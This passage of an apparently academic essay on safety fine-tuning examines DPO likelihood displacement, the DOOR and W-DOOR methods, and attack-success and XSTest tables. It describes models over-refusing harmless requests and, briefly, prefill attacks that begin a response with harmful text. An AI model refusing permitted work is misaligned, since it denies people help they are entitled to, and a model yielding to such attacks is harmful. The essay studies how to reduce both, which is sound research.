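The likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found in DPO arises from a similar conflict. Let $u_w$ and $u_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $u_w-u_l$, so the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

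$$\lVert u_w\rVert^2-\langle u_w,u_l\rangle \qquad\text{and}\qquad \langle u_w,u_l\rangle-\lVert u_l\rVert^2.$$

The preferred response becomes less likely whenever the inner product of $u_w$ and $u_l$ exceeds the squared length of $u_w$. Suppose $u_w$ has length 1, $u_l$ has length 2, and their inner product is 1.6. The change is then $-0.6$ for the preferred response and $-2.4$ for the rejected one. The margin grows by 1.8, so the loss falls even though both responses have become less likely. Razin and colleagues identify risky pairs with a score of the same form, which uses sums of the model's hidden states in place of gradients.

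A group weight multiplies the entire gradient step. If training on a harmful pair lowers the probability of the preferred refusal, doubling the pair's weight makes that probability fall twice as fast. To avoid this, the developer has to remove such pairs or train on a loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred response.

### A study in which both errors fell

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that DPO's gradient toward the preferred response shrinks as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows. A group weight multiplies that gradient and the gradient against the rejected response by the same factor, so it can't change their ratio.

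DOOR uses two separate training terms. One trains the model to refuse even after the first words of a harmful answer, and its gradient doesn't fade. The other lowers the probability of the harmful response relative to the reference model. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the words that matter most for a refusal, such as "cannot".

Zhao and colleagues trained two models for ten epochs on 400 harmful prompts and 400 general instructions. The table shows how often an attack succeeded by starting the model's response with harmful text, and how often the model refused XSTest prompts:

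| Method | Attack success, Llama-3-8B | XSTest refusals, Llama-3-8B | Attack success, Gemma-2-2B | XSTest refusals, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 40.9% | 34.6% | 42.2% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 7.1% | 39.6% | 1.0% | 40.0% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 45.6% | 6.0% | 43.8% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 40.7% | 0.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 44.0% | 0.5% | 44.0% |

On Gemma, most of the protection against attacks appeared in the first epoch. Over the remaining epochs, attack success and false refusals both fell with W-DOOR, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear trade-off" between the two errors. If weights only moved a model along a fixed trade-off curve, one error would have risen as the other fell, so longer training seems to have improved the curve.

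W-DOOR ended with more XSTest refusals than the original models, so the later decline only partly reversed an early increase. DOOR and plain fine-tuning ended with slightly fewer than the original models and greatly reduced successful attacks. Large safety gains therefore need not increase false refusals, but these two methods reduced false refusals by at most about two percentage points.

The XSTest figures may also be unreliable, because Zhao and colleagues report using 350 safe prompts and the benchmark has 250. If the other 100 came from its unsafe prompts, many of the refusals were correct. The rates for DOOR and W-DOOR are also identical across two different models, which could be a coincidence or a reporting error.

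### Contrasting pairs that exist but are rare

Supporters of reweighting can accept much of this evidence. Xue and colleagues' trigger-based examples and Chen and colleagues' 100 benign-sensitive prompts are the kind of data that GR-DPO needs. Even after a developer collects such prompts, they may be a tiny part of a large training set, and an average loss may give them too little weight.

Reweighting can work even when a group has few examples. Only about 1% of the training images in the bird dataset showed waterbirds on land, yet with group DRO those images were enough to make the network rely less on the background. The calculation with two gradients supports the same argument for refusals, since equal weights corrected the drift toward refusing the Python question without any new data.

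Reweighting can't compensate for a group that is missing from the data. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found a missing group in data for guard models, which classify other models' responses as harmful or harmless. In one dataset, none of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts was labelled both a refusal and harmful.

Giving examples more weight also does little to make up for a lack of variety among them. If the 100 benign-sensitive pairs are all about computing, more weight on them may teach the model to answer questions about killing processes but leave it refusing questions about killing bacteria. The bird photographs may be a misleading guide here, because they repeat the same few kinds of background, whereas a harmless request can sound dangerous in many ways.

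The better remedy may therefore depend on which benign-sensitive prompts the training data already contains. If there are none, or they are all alike, writing new ones should come first. If they are varied but heavily outnumbered, weighting could bring much of the benefit with little extra effort. To separate the two effects, an experiment could vary the number of distinct benign-sensitive pairs at a fixed total weight, then vary the weight with the pairs fixed, but none of these studies did both.
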